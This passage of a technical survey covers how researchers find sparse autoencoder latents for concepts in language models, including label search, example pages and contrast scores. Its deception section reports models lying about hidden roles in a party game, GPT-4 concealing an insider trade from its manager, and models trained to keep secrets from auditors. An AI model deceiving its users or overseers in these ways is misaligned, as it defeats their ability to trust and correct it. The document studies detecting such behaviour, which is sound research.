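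A label search cannot find a latent that has no label, whatever the query. Jiang and colleagues used a dictionary of 65,536 latents that the interpretability company Goodfire trained on layer 50 of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They found labels for only 61,521 latents, leaving 4,015, or about 6%, without one. They suggest that the labels may be missing because Goodfire removed a significant portion of the harmful features. If so, the gaps are concentrated among the concepts that safety researchers most want to find.

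Finally, a search can miss the right latent because it returns only the results ranked above a cut-off. Even if only one label in 100,000 is closer to the query than the right latent's label, that latent ranks about 500th in a search of 50 million, though it would probably rank first in a dictionary of 16,000. Restricting the search to one dictionary therefore helps a great deal, but the searcher has to know which layer to search.

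Jiang and colleagues come close to measuring these losses. They wrote 30 to 50 queries for each of six collections of text and scored how well the chosen latents retrieved matching documents. Leaving out the reordering step made the results slightly worse. Relabelling the latents from two large text collections improved retrieval on similar texts. But good document retrieval doesn't imply high search recall, because their method combines several latents for each query and can succeed without the one that tracks the concept best.

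### Looking for deception by its label

"Deception" can refer to a text's subject or to something the model is doing. A latent may be active on crime stories about liars but stay at zero when the model itself lies. An automated label is likely to mention deception whether the latent responds to the subject or to the behavior.

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether latents with such labels are active when a model lies. They adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which players belong to hidden factions. The prompt begins with an instruction to play ruthlessly to win and includes an invented transcript of the first five rounds and part of the sixth. The model plays the Fascist Leader, and its side wins immediately if the other players elect it president. The others demand to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. Lying is against the rules, but nobody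 enforces them and the new president can pardon offenders.

All 38 models lied about their faction at least once. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran each model between two and 30 times, and the rate of lying varied. Grok 3, for example, lied in two of its ten runs. They also tried six models in a version with Snails and Slugs instead of political parties, and all six lied.

To find relevant latents, they searched the labels of a 16,000-latent Gemma Scope dictionary with words such as "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood". Four of the resulting latents had these labels:

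- "deception and betrayal" (14971)
- "falsehoods in political speech" (1741)
- "deception and manipulation" (6442)
- "misinformation in news contexts" (10248)

All four were inactive during most of the lies. The only reliably active latent was 5665, whose label was about secrecy in interactions. DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that automated labels are a brittle basis for detecting deception. They give no activation rates, and an appendix describes 14971, 1741 and 5665 as "consistently flagged", which may mean only that the searches kept returning them.

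The result for latent 5665 is hard to interpret without a comparison. The game's rules keep every player's role hidden, so secrecy is a theme of the prompt whether or not the model lies. Connecting the latent with lying would require running the same game with the model as an honest Liberal and checking whether the latent stays inactive.

The dormant latents raise a similar problem. The full prompt introduces the game as one of "trust, deception, and dangerous elections" and discusses lying at length. Unless the shortened version for smaller hardware left this out, a latent for the subject of deception should be active somewhere in the prompt. If the four latents were dormant even there, their labels are probably wrong or too broad. If they were dormant only on the model's speech, the labels could accurately describe latents that track the subject of deception but not the act. The study doesn't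 report results for the prompt and the model's speech separately.

DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that either the labels are inadequate or the model's deception is spread over many latents. Two other explanations fit the results equally well. A dictionary of 16,000 latents is small by current standards and may have no latent for strategic lying. Or the model may represent its false claim as a move in a game, like a bluff in poker, rather than as an attempt to deceive anyone. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that the results can't support any claim about spontaneous deception, because the model was instructed to play ruthlessly.

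The same latents also stayed inactive on some transcripts from a 2024 study by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, used an insider tip and hid this from its manager. This is slight evidence against the game explanation, but the trading scenario is also fictional, and the transcripts were a selection from the study.

Other work suggests that activations can contain information about deceit. *AgentDecept* (2026) used linear probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, on the model GLM-4.7-Flash as it read transcripts of Gemini agents. Given one transcript with falsification and one without, the probe scored the one with falsification higher about 98% of the time. But at a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 19% of the transcripts with falsification. Because the probed model was reading another model's output,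 the result is about recognizing falsehood in a text. It doesn't show that a model's activations contain information about its own lies, or that an SAE would have a latent for them.

### The insider-trading comparison

DeLeeuw and colleagues contrast the game with a second experiment that chose latents without using labels. They built 149 prompts from the wording of the GPT-4 trading scenario and sorted the responses into executed trades, trades found but not executed, and refusals, which were the majority. They then ranked latents by the absolute difference in average activation between the executed trades and the refusals. In plots of the activations, the two groups formed visibly separate clusters, in dictionaries for both an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

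They read this as evidence that unlabelled activations can reveal what labels miss. But the labels of the top latents in the smaller model suggest a simpler explanation:

- "Quantity fields in structured data" (48374)
- "Securities market regulation" (10180)
- "Financial trading transactions" (17289)
- "Trade execution code patterns" (23723)

A response that executes a trade has to contain an order with a quantity to buy or sell. A refusal doesn't, and it is more likely to mention the law. Latents for order forms and regulation would therefore separate the two groups even if the model had no representation of deception. The experiment also doesn't compare lies with honest answers. DeLeeuw and colleagues sorted responses by whether they made the trade, but in the original scenario the deception came afterward, when GPT-4 hid its reason for the trade from its manager.

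The two experiments therefore differ in the task and the method of choosing latents. To show that the labels were the problem in the game, researchers would have to rank latents by activation difference there too, using honest and dishonest answers from the same model. With 65,000 latents and only 149 prompts, some latents will differ between the groups by chance, so the top ones would also need testing on new prompts. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary and note that they had no computing budget and too few runs for most statistical comparisons.

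### Steering latents labelled for deception

If a latent really represents deception, we might expect turning it down to make the model more honest. DeLeeuw and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.3 70B in the Snails and Slugs version of the game, using Goodfire's tool, which lets a user set a latent from −1 (complete suppression) to +1. They picked over 100 latents by hand, including some with labels about deception, lying, scheming, concealment and identity.

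Llama kept claiming to be a Snail. It lied with the latent for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" set to either −1 or +1, and turning down any single latent with a deception label never produced an honest answer. To check the tool, the researchers suppressed a latent for bananas, and the model stopped mentioning them. This shows that suppression can remove a topic, but it is weak evidence about whether suppression can stop lying, because the model can lie without mentioning deception.

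There were three exceptions:

- Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie, but badly damaged the coherence of the text.
- Raising "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" to its maximum produced guilty admissions in the style of a public apology.
- Raising "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie in response to prompts that otherwise got honest answers.

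A search for honesty or deception would be unlikely to return the latent that produced the second exception. In the third, at least one latent with a deception label did affect whether the model lied. DeLeeuw and colleagues also acknowledge that some latents for lying may be so closely tied to playing the game that suppressing them keeps the model from playing properly.

The samples are also small, with only a handful of runs per setting. They can rule out a latent whose suppression reliably stops the lying, but not one with a moderate effect. If suppressing a latent reduced the rate of lying from 100% to 70%, the model would still lie in three runs out of three about a third of the time ($0.7^3 \approx 0.34$). Even a precise null result would not show that the label is wrong, because latents that detect a concept often steer poorly.

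There is also evidence that steering latents found through such labels can change a model's answers. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) steered six latents in the same Llama model, also through Goodfire. All six had labels about deception or role-play, and one was the "tactical deception and misdirection methods" latent that had failed to stop the lies in the game. They told the model to focus on its own act of focusing, then asked whether it was conscious at that moment. In each trial, they steered two to four of the latents together, at strengths of 0.4 to 0.6 in either direction. The model said yes in 96% of 50 trials with the latents suppressed and in 16% of 50 trials with them amplified.

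Nobody knows the answer to that question, so the result can't show whether the latents control honesty. A second test used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to invite common misconceptions. The model's truthfulness score was 0.44 with the latents suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, and it was higher with them suppressed in 28 of 29 categories. Berg and colleagues suggest that the latents may belong to a general honesty axis.

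The large gap on TruthfulQA is between the model with the latents suppressed and the model with them amplified. Suppression may make the model more truthful than it normally is, or amplification may make it worse at answering questions. Comparisons with the unsteered model, and with equally strong steering of unrelated latents, would help distinguish these possibilities. Some of the amplified answers also suggest that the latents bring up deception as a subject, as a latent for text about deception might well do. In one, the model called itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness".

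The two studies are compatible. The game's prompt gives the model a strong reason to lie, while its answer to a question about consciousness or a common misconception may be more evenly balanced, so that steering of similar strength changes it. Berg and colleagues also steered several latents together, whereas most of the attempts in the game seem to have changed one at a time. Together, the results make it unlikely that these latents are unrelated to deception, but they don't establish that any of them tracks the model's own lies.

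### Labels compared with raw tokens

Labels would be easier to judge if researchers knew in advance what there was to find. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, arranged this by training models to keep secrets. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without writing it. Another gives answers that fit the user's gender but denies knowing it. A third follows encoded instructions in the prompt but does not reveal them. A smaller language model, the auditor, then guesses the secret from a conversation, with or without information from the secret-keeping model's activations.

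They ranked latents by a score adapted from document search:

$$\text{score}(f) = \left(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} a_f(i)\right)\log\frac{1}{d_f}.$$

Here $S$ is a set of chosen tokens in the conversation, $a_f(i)$ is the activation of latent $f$ at token $i$, and $d_f$ is the share of a large body of text on which the latent is active. The logarithm favours rare latents. At equal average activation, a latent active on one token in 10,000 scores twice as high as one active on one in 100. This keeps latents for common grammar out of the top ranks, but it also lowers the rank of latents for broad concepts.

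The auditor received either the top latents' labels or the tokens closest to each latent's direction. In other conditions, it received tokens read directly from the activations, without an SAE. On ordinary conversations, in which the secret affects the answers, the SAE information and the direct readings both helped the auditor in most settings. The same information from the original model, before the secret training, did not help or even misled the auditor, so the gain came from the secret rather than from the extra text. The exception was the model with encoded instructions, whose original version could already decode some of them.

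Overall, tokens helped more than labels. Cywiński and colleagues explain that tokens are more direct evidence for secrets as specific as a word or a gender, while labels are broader and their usefulness depends on their quality. If a latent's nearest token is "gold" and its label is "precious metals and jewellery", the auditor can copy the answer from the token but has to guess it from the label, even though the label is accurate. Some of the tokens came from methods that use no SAE, so the comparison is not purely between two descriptions of the same latents. It also favours tokens, since the secret word is itself a token. No single token would reveal a secret such as a habit of flattering the user. The auditors were also small models, with four or eight billion parameters, and a stronger model might get more out of a broad label.

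The results also depended on the conversation. When the user asked for the secret outright, information from the activations still helped the auditor identify the gender and the encoded instructions, but neither labels nor tokens helped much with the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues think this is because the model can refuse such a request without drawing on the secret, so the secret is present in its activations in only some conversations. The same model's activations were more useful to the auditor when it was giving hints.

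## Reading the texts that activate a latent most

A searcher who distrusts a latent's label can read the evidence behind it, the texts that activate the latent most. Reading is slow, so it usually comes after a label search or a test passage has produced a shortlist, when the searcher has to decide whether any latent on it tracks the concept. A searcher who rejects the right latent at this point wastes the work that found it.

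### How a page of examples is built

To build the page, a program runs the model over a sample of text, records each latent's activation at every token, ranks the passages by the latent's highest activation in each, and keeps the top few. Neuronpedia lists its settings for each dictionary. For one dictionary of Pythia 70M, a very small research model, the sample is 32,768 passages of 128 tokens (about 4.2 million tokens) from the Pile, a large public collection of text. For a dictionary of Llama 3.1 8B, it is 24,576 passages of the same length (about 3.1 million tokens) from another collection, SlimPajama.

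Samples of this size are too small for rare concepts. A concept that comes up once in 12 million tokens has about an even chance of having a latent in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, but a sample of 4.2 million tokens would contain only 0.35 mentions of it on average. If mentions are scattered independently, the sample has a 70% chance of containing none. The page for the concept's latent would then be empty or show whatever else activates it.

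The passages can also be too short to show what a latent responds to. The Llama dictionary has a listed context size of 1,024 tokens, but the passages on its pages are only 128 tokens long. If a latent is active where an author contradicts a statement made several hundred tokens earlier, no passage on its page can contain both statements. In one of Neuronpedia's methods, the labelling model gets even less text, only 24 tokens around the peak.

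Ranking texts by their peak activation puts a passage in which one token activates the latent very strongly above one that activates it moderately throughout, as a sarcastic review might. The list of top texts is also short. Han and colleagues, for example, started from the top ten texts on Neuronpedia's pages.

### Meanings that change with the corpus

The best-known warning about top examples predates the use of SAEs on language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early Google language model. They took about 625,000 sentences from four corpora (Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels) and read the ten sentences in each corpus that activated a neuron most.

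For neuron 221, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as a wartime pilot ramming a German bomber. In the novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list looks coherent, so someone who saw only one would have had no reason to doubt it. A searcher looking for historical events would have accepted the neuron after reading the Wikipedia sentences but rejected it after reading the Quora questions. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the 25 neurons they annotated.

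Bolukbasi and colleagues also annotated top sentences for 33 random directions in BERT's activation space, which there was no particular reason to expect to be meaningful. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of these lists, compared with 80% for neurons and 14% for random sets of ten sentences. They explain that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be alike, and that each corpus occupies its own region of the space. The number of patterns found also depended on the annotator, with one finding 1.6 per list and another 0.56. So a theme common to the top ten texts is weak evidence that a unit tracks that theme.

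SAE latents should be less prone to this illusion. A BERT neuron has a value for every sentence, so every corpus produces a top ten, even if nothing in it is relevant. A latent is zero on almost all text, so a corpus without its concept should contain few texts that activate it. Still, a latent can easily have one meaning in web text and another in code. It helps to compare peak activations between corpora. If the top text in one corpus activates the latent only a tenth as strongly as the top text in another, all the texts in the first corpus's list activate it weakly by comparison.

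More recently, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much the scores of SAE labels depend on the examples in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They tested roughly 250 latents per experiment on the Pile, C4 (a web collection), Wikipedia and code. They calculated what share of the variation in detection scores came from stable differences between latents, and treated anything below 0.5 as poor. The share was 0.15 for one model and 0.41 for another when they changed the corpus, and 0.18 and 0.07 when they drew new examples from the same corpus. A latent that looks easy to interpret with one set of examples may therefore look confusing with another.

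Some latents are specific to code or to encyclopedias, which would explain part of the difference between corpora. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between the Pile and C4, which they regard as similar. Small sample size is a more likely cause. Each corpus had 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, so a latent active on one token in 10,000 would have had only 32 activating tokens. The labels stayed similar while their scores changed, at least by automated measures of similarity, so this differs from the case of neuron 221.

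Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking an interpretation on several datasets. A searcher can also choose a dataset in which the concept is common. The Dart latent would be much easier to recognise from its activations on a few thousand source files than from its page of general web text.

### When another meaning fills the list

Suppose a polysemantic latent responds to two concepts, A and B, and the searcher is looking for B. If B accounts for a share $p$ of the activating texts and activates the latent as strongly as A does, the top $n$ texts are in effect a random draw. The probability that none of them is about B is

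$$(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 10\%$ and 20 examples, the chance of seeing no text about B is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. With $p = 2\%$, it is about 67%. For a 95% chance of seeing B at least once, the searcher would need 29 examples at 10% and 149 at 2%. Even then, the searcher could easily dismiss one odd text among many as noise. At 10%, a set of 20 examples has fewer than two texts about B 39% of the time.

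A longer list may not help if B activates the latent more weakly than A does. Suppose 1,000 texts activate the latent, and the 900 about A all rank above every text about B. The first text about B is then number 901, so extending the list from 20 texts to 500 still adds no texts about B.

Han and colleagues found a mild version of this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. One latent is strongly active on "terrestrial" and weakly active on "aquatic" when both words appear in the same list of habitats. Neuronpedia's label covers only land. They found the weak response only by testing the latent on new sentences.

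A latent's precision for a concept depends on the text. If only 10% of a latent's activations on general text concern B, its precision for B there is 0.1, which few people would accept, and it is fair to ask whether the dictionary contains B at all. But the unit that is active on both "amnesty" and "Armstrong" would be a poor detector of the astronaut in a newspaper archive and could be a good one in a collection of books about space flight, where amnesties seldom come up. A searcher who knows what texts the latent will be used on may therefore want to find it, and a page of examples from general web text can easily leave out B.

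### Sampling across the activation range

A searcher can find a latent's weaker meanings by reading texts from the whole range of its activations. Paulo and colleagues compared labels based on the top examples with labels based on examples drawn either at random from all activations or in equal numbers from different parts of the range. Both broader samples significantly improved the labels' scores. Adding more examples helped much less, and the scores stopped rising at around 40. The scores were based on passages from the whole range, which favours labels made from the same mixture, but this scoring suits a searcher who wants to know everything that activates a latent.

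Labelling methods now often combine top examples with examples from across the activation range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the labelling model up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the latent's nonzero activations. If B makes up the weakest 10% of activations, it fills 40% of the lowest quarter, and the five examples from that quarter miss it with a probability of $0.6^5$, or about 8%. The top examples would always miss it. If B makes up only the weakest 2%, the five examples miss it 66% of the time, about as often as 20 random examples from the full range would.

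In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) divide a unit's activations more finely, into 20 bands, and draw 100 examples, giving less weight to activations in more crowded bands. Most activations are close to zero, so an unweighted draw would contain few strong ones. The weighted draw keeps the strong examples and still covers the rest of the range.

However, the examples have to come from text that activates the latent, not from the corpus as a whole. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes a hypothetical latent that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A few dozen random passages would probably contain neither, so a reader could not use them to test any label for the latent.

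Broader samples can lead human readers, like labelling models, to write vague descriptions. Reading each band separately avoids this. If the strong examples are all about amnesties and the weak ones are mixed but include the name Armstrong several times, the searcher can follow up on Armstrong without explaining the rest.

### Giving one latent several descriptions

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues introduced PRISM, a method for separating the meanings of a single unit. They ran models over 512-token excerpts from C4 and averaged each unit's activation over each excerpt. For each unit, they took 1,000 excerpts at evenly spaced ranks from the top 1%. They used a second model to convert these excerpts into embeddings and a standard algorithm to group them into five clusters by similarity. They then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 excerpts with the highest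 average activation in each cluster and had it write a description, which produced five descriptions per unit.

To score a description, they had Gemini write ten texts that fitted it and compared the unit's average activation on these with its activation on 1,000 control texts. The score, AUC, is the probability that a text written from the description activates the unit more than a control text does, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They tested about 60 units in each of four models. The last column of the table gives the score of an existing method that writes one description per unit. This method is from Bills and colleagues for GPT-2 XL and from Gur-Arieh and colleagues for the other three models.

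| Units | Best of PRISM's five | Average of PRISM's five | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small SAE latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Some of the gap between 0.85 and 0.64 for GPT-2 XL comes from picking the best of five descriptions, which tends to raise the score even if all five are guesses. When Kopf and colleagues shuffled the descriptions among neurons, the average dropped to 0.52, but the best of five still scored 0.65. It is therefore fairer to compare 0.85 with 0.65. That improvement suggests that at least one of the five descriptions usually captures something a GPT-2 XL neuron responds to.

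SAE latents showed no such improvement. Kopf and colleagues take this as evidence that neurons can be interpreted more reliably than latents. But their design suits neurons, which have some value on every text. A latent that is active in only 0.01% of excerpts would be active in about ten of the 1,000 they sampled, so the clusters would consist almost entirely of unrelated text. Their scoring also puts latents at a disadvantage. It counts a tie as a failure, and two texts on which a latent is zero are tied, which may explain how an average fell below 0.5. PRISM's idea has not been tested on a sample containing only texts that activate the latent.

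They also sampled from lower parts of the activation range, using GPT-2 XL neurons. The best descriptions from the top quarter scored 0.85, the same as those from the top 1%. Those from the lowest quarter scored 0.69, close to the 0.68 for descriptions of randomly chosen sentences, so weak activations of these neurons contained little that Gemini could describe. The low end of a neuron's range is not comparable to the weak but nonzero activations of a latent, however, so these scores give little evidence about how far down a latent's range it is worth reading.

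Giving a neuron several descriptions helps a search only if the descriptions are specific. PRISM's descriptions of one GPT-2 XL neuron, which OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning, include quantities and time periods, indefinite articles, and "Personal experiences or opinions". The last is too vague for many queries to lead to the neuron through it. For another neuron, one of Kopf's co-authors labelled the clusters without seeing Gemini's descriptions, and mentioned encryption and separation where Gemini had written about recollection and personal experiences. If the co-author was right, someone searching PRISM's output for encryption would still miss the neuron.

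The number of clusters is also fixed at five, so a unit with one meaning gets five versions of the same description, and a sixth meaning has no cluster of its own. The method is practical for a shortlist of latents, but it takes about nine minutes per unit on a high-end graphics processor, so a dictionary of 256,000 latents would need over 38,000 hours.

Sorting texts by topic can also separate texts that activate a latent for the same reason, or group texts that activate it for different reasons. Golimblevskaia and colleagues instead work out which units in earlier layers and which earlier tokens contributed most to the activation on each text, then cluster texts with similar contributors. They do this for transcoders, whose structure makes these contributions easier to calculate.

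### Latents that are inactive on similar texts

A page of examples contains only texts that activate the latent, so it leaves out texts about the same thing that don't. A latent that activates on a tenth of harmful requests can therefore have as convincing a page as one that activates on all of them.

Tian, Tian and Hu measured this difference in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). For each latent, they collected 15 short activating texts, ten from the top and five from the rest of the range, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen. GPT-4.1 mini read the 15 texts, with the activating tokens marked, and wrote ten new ones that shared the same traits and varied as much. For a latent with examples about watermelons, the new texts might mention a watermelon-eating contest or a craving for watermelon during pregnancy. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the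 new texts that activate it.

They deliberately left out the latent's label, so a low score can't be the result of a bad label. In early trials, adding an automated description made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the descriptions were sometimes too general.

When the test was applied to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, most latents scored well. But among 1,347 latents whose labels had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, including 23 at 0.2 or lower. At least half of the new texts did not activate each of these 82 latents, even though the latents have clear examples and good labels. One known cause is absorption, in which a narrower latent activates instead.

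The new texts might have been bad imitations, so Tian and colleagues had people check them. The annotators saw several texts that activate a latent and one further text, without knowing where it came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it. They rated only one of the 62 failed texts as unrelated, and none of the texts written for a different latent as more than weakly related. The check was small, with 102 judgements in all, and at least one of the annotators was among the paper's authors, but it makes bad imitation an unlikely explanation for most of the failures.

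Latents in larger dictionaries were also less likely, on average, to respond to a given example of their concept. Sensitivity averaged between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. The decline remained when Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often latents are active, and it appeared in all seven types of SAE they tested.

These figures cover a minority of latents. Tian and colleagues dropped any latent with fewer than 15 activating texts in two million tokens, which excludes the rarest concepts. They also shortened each text to the activating token and ten tokens on either side, and dropped the latent if fewer than 90% of the shortened texts still activated it. Of the 10,000 latents they sampled from the million-latent dictionary, 2,061 remained. In the comparison of dictionary sizes, the shortening rule alone removed 51% of latents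 from the 65,000-latent dictionary and 79% from the million-latent one.

The rule was meant to keep missing context from lowering a latent's score, but it probably makes latents in general look more reliable than they are. In 112 smaller dictionaries, average sensitivity was 0.83 before the rule and 0.98 after it. The 6% therefore describes fairly common latents that need little context. If a latent fails the rule because it is inactive on its own examples once they are cut to 21 tokens, a reader who sees only a short snippet on an example page may not be seeing what activates it.

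Low sensitivity can lead a searcher to reject the right latent. Suppose the searcher writes three sentences about the concept and keeps a latent only if all three activate it. If each sentence is an independent trial, a latent with a sensitivity of 0.86, about average for a million-latent dictionary, fails this test 36% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 0.5 fails 88% of the time. If the searcher rejects a latent only when none of the three sentences activates it, the rates drop to 0.3% and 12.5%.

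The test works better with more sentences and a lower threshold. If at least three of ten sentences must activate the latent, a latent with a sensitivity of 0.5 fails only about 5% of the time. Most latents are active so rarely that three activations in ten sentences are hard to explain by chance. A word or phrase that the sentences share could still be the cause, so the searcher should also run similar sentences without the concept. The ten sentences should differ from one another, because a latent that doesn't activate on one phrasing probably won't activate on a near copy.

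The concept's position in the text also matters. In about 30% of the texts that GPT-4.1 mini wrote, the token meant to activate the latent had five or fewer tokens before it, and these texts failed to activate the latent more often. Eight latents had high interpretability scores but a sensitivity of zero, and for three of them the new texts may have failed because they opened with the words meant to activate the latent. A searcher can avoid this by putting a sentence or two of ordinary text before the concept.

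Real sentences about a concept also vary more than GPT-4.1 mini's imitations, which stay close to 15 known examples. If a latent's baseball examples are mostly game reports, it may respond to nearly all imitations of them and still be inactive on a novel about a retired pitcher. Its recall for baseball would then be well below its sensitivity, and a searcher who tested it on sentences from the novel would reject it.

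## Comparing activations on contrasting sets of text

A searcher can use contrasting texts to rank every latent in a dictionary, including those with false or missing labels. The searcher runs the model and autoencoder on positive texts, which contain the concept, and negative texts, which lack it, then pools each latent's activations over the tokens into one value per text. A score measures how much each latent's values differ between the two sets, and the searcher inspects the latents with the highest scores.

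Researchers often use labels again at that last step, with the same risk as in an inference search. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) looks for latents behind toxic language. It ranks latents on a sequence of profane and derogatory terms, without a negative set, and takes the five with the highest activations and the ten that are active on the most tokens. It then drops any whose Neuronpedia explanation looks irrelevant.

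### What each score rewards

The average pooled value of latent $i$ is $\bar a_i^{+}$ over the positive texts and $\bar a_i^{-}$ over the negative texts. Four scores are common.

- The mean difference is $\bar a_i^{+} - \bar a_i^{-}$. It favours latents with large values, and some latents have much larger values than others whatever they track.
- The frequency difference is the share of positive texts on which the latent is active minus the share of negative texts. It ignores strength and favours latents that respond to most of the positive set. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) keeps the top 300 latents by this score, then drops those that barely change the model's output.
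- Cohen's $d$ is the mean difference divided by $s_i$, the pooled standard deviation of the latent's values within the two sets. It favours latents whose values differ consistently, whatever their scale.
- ROC-AUC is the AUC that Kopf and colleagues used, here the chance that a positive text has a higher value than a negative one, with ties usually counting half. It depends only on the order of the values, so a few extreme texts can't dominate it.

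Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used the last two and a frequency ratio, which divides the positive share by the negative share after adding 0.01 to both. The ratio favours latents that are almost never active on negative texts, even if they respond to few positive ones.

Three invented latents show how much the scores can disagree. Latent A has the value 4 on 20% of the positive texts and is never active on the negative ones. Latent B has the value 30 on 60% of the positive texts and 50% of the negative ones. Latent C has the value 1 on 90% of the positive texts and 30% of the negative ones.

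| Latent | Mean difference | Frequency difference | Frequency ratio | Cohen's $d$ | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (narrow, precise) | 0.8 | 0.20 | 21 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| B (strong, unselective) | 3.0 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| C (weak, reliable) | 0.6 | 0.60 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.80 |

The mean difference ranks B first, although B hardly distinguishes the two sets. The frequency ratio ranks A first, and the other three scores rank C first. If the concept is baseball and A tracks the World Series, a searcher may want to see A, but latents like C could fill a short list ranked by Cohen's $d$.

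Dividing by the spread can also give a high score to a latent whose values hardly vary, even when the difference is trivial. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) kept the raw difference partly because noise inflated the standardised version. It also redrew its texts at random 500 times and recorded how often each latent stayed in the top 50. This check takes little compute and shows whether a ranking depends on a handful of texts.

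The choice of score can matter a great deal even when everything else is fixed. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), a study of image generators, used each of five rules to choose the same number of latents from the same set of dictionaries. Steering with the latents chosen by absolute mean difference passed a strict test for the concept "cat" in 2 of 48 cases, compared with 21 of 48 for latents chosen by a rule from earlier work on removing concepts from image generators. The test measures whether steering produces the concept, so it doesn't show which rule finds the latents that best detect it.

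### Pooling over tokens

Before any of these scores applies, the searcher has to reduce each latent's values on a text to one number, and this step can reverse the ranking. In a text of 200 tokens, suppose a latent for the concept is active once, at strength 8, and a latent for the text's style is active on 20 tokens at strength 2. Their averages over the text are

$$\frac{8}{200} = 0.04 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{20 \times 2}{200} = 0.2,$$

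so the style latent comes out five times as high. If the searcher takes each latent's maximum instead, the concept latent comes out four times as high, at 8 against 2. The "mean" in mean difference is an average over texts, so it works with either kind of pooling. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), for example, takes the maximum over tokens first and then ranks latents by mean difference.

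Taking the maximum suits concepts that a text expresses in one place. It works less well for diffuse concepts such as sarcasm, as does ranking texts by their peak. A latent with the value 0.5 on all 200 tokens has a higher average than the other two latents but a lower maximum. A third option is to read only the last token, whose activation can depend on everything before it. Templeton and colleagues did this with prompts that contained little more than the concept's name. In a longer text, a latent that is active on the word "shortstop" may well be back at zero by the last token.

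Published comparisons mostly favour the maximum, though few of them concern finding latents. *CorrSteer* (2025), which ranks SAE latents by their correlation with success on a task, got better results with the maximum than with the average on tasks whose answers are several tokens long. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which concerns detecting false statements by language models, the maximum did better in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, but by only about two points of AUC, and the pooled values did not come from an SAE. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) scored texts for environmental, social and governance content, and found that the last token worked best for the environmental task and the maximum for the other two.

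The maximum also depends on the length of the text. If an irrelevant latent is active on one token in 1,000 at random, it is active somewhere in 6% of texts of 64 tokens and in 39% of texts of 500 tokens. When the positive texts are longer, as when worked solutions are compared with bare answers, thousands of irrelevant latents will seem to respond more to them. Cutting all texts to the same length removes this effect, and averaging activations mostly removes it too. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared prompts of different lengths by summing activations, then repeated the analysis with averages and reached the same conclusions. A searcher who doesn't know whether the concept is local or diffuse can rank the dictionary by maximum and by average, and read both shortlists.

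### Why the right latent stays off the shortlist

The positive texts may contain little of the concept even when they are tagged correctly, especially after they are cut into short passages. A long solution to a mathematics problem may show the writer abandoning one approach and trying another, but most 64-token passages from it won't.

A related problem is a latent that responds to only part of the positive set. Suppose a latent is active at a constant strength on a share $r$ of the positive texts and never on the negative ones. With sets of equal size,

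$$d = \sqrt{\frac{2r}{1-r}}, \qquad \text{AUC} = \frac{1+r}{2}.$$

At $r = 0.5$, $d$ is 1.41 and the AUC is 0.75. At $r = 0.1$, they fall to 0.47 and 0.55, even though the latent is still active only on positive texts. If the dictionary splits baseball among several latents, each may rank below a general latent for sports journalism. Ranking latents separately on each part of the positive set helps if the searcher can guess the parts. Scoring latents against many human-assigned tags is a more systematic way to do this. The searcher can also find some low-ranked latents through other latents with similar directions.

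The concept may also appear in both sets of text. If every positive text and 40% of the negative ones mention baseball, a latent that activates on 86% of texts mentioning baseball has a frequency difference of only 0.52 between the sets. If both sets mention baseball equally often, the difference disappears. This happens easily when the searcher builds matched pairs of texts that are too similar.

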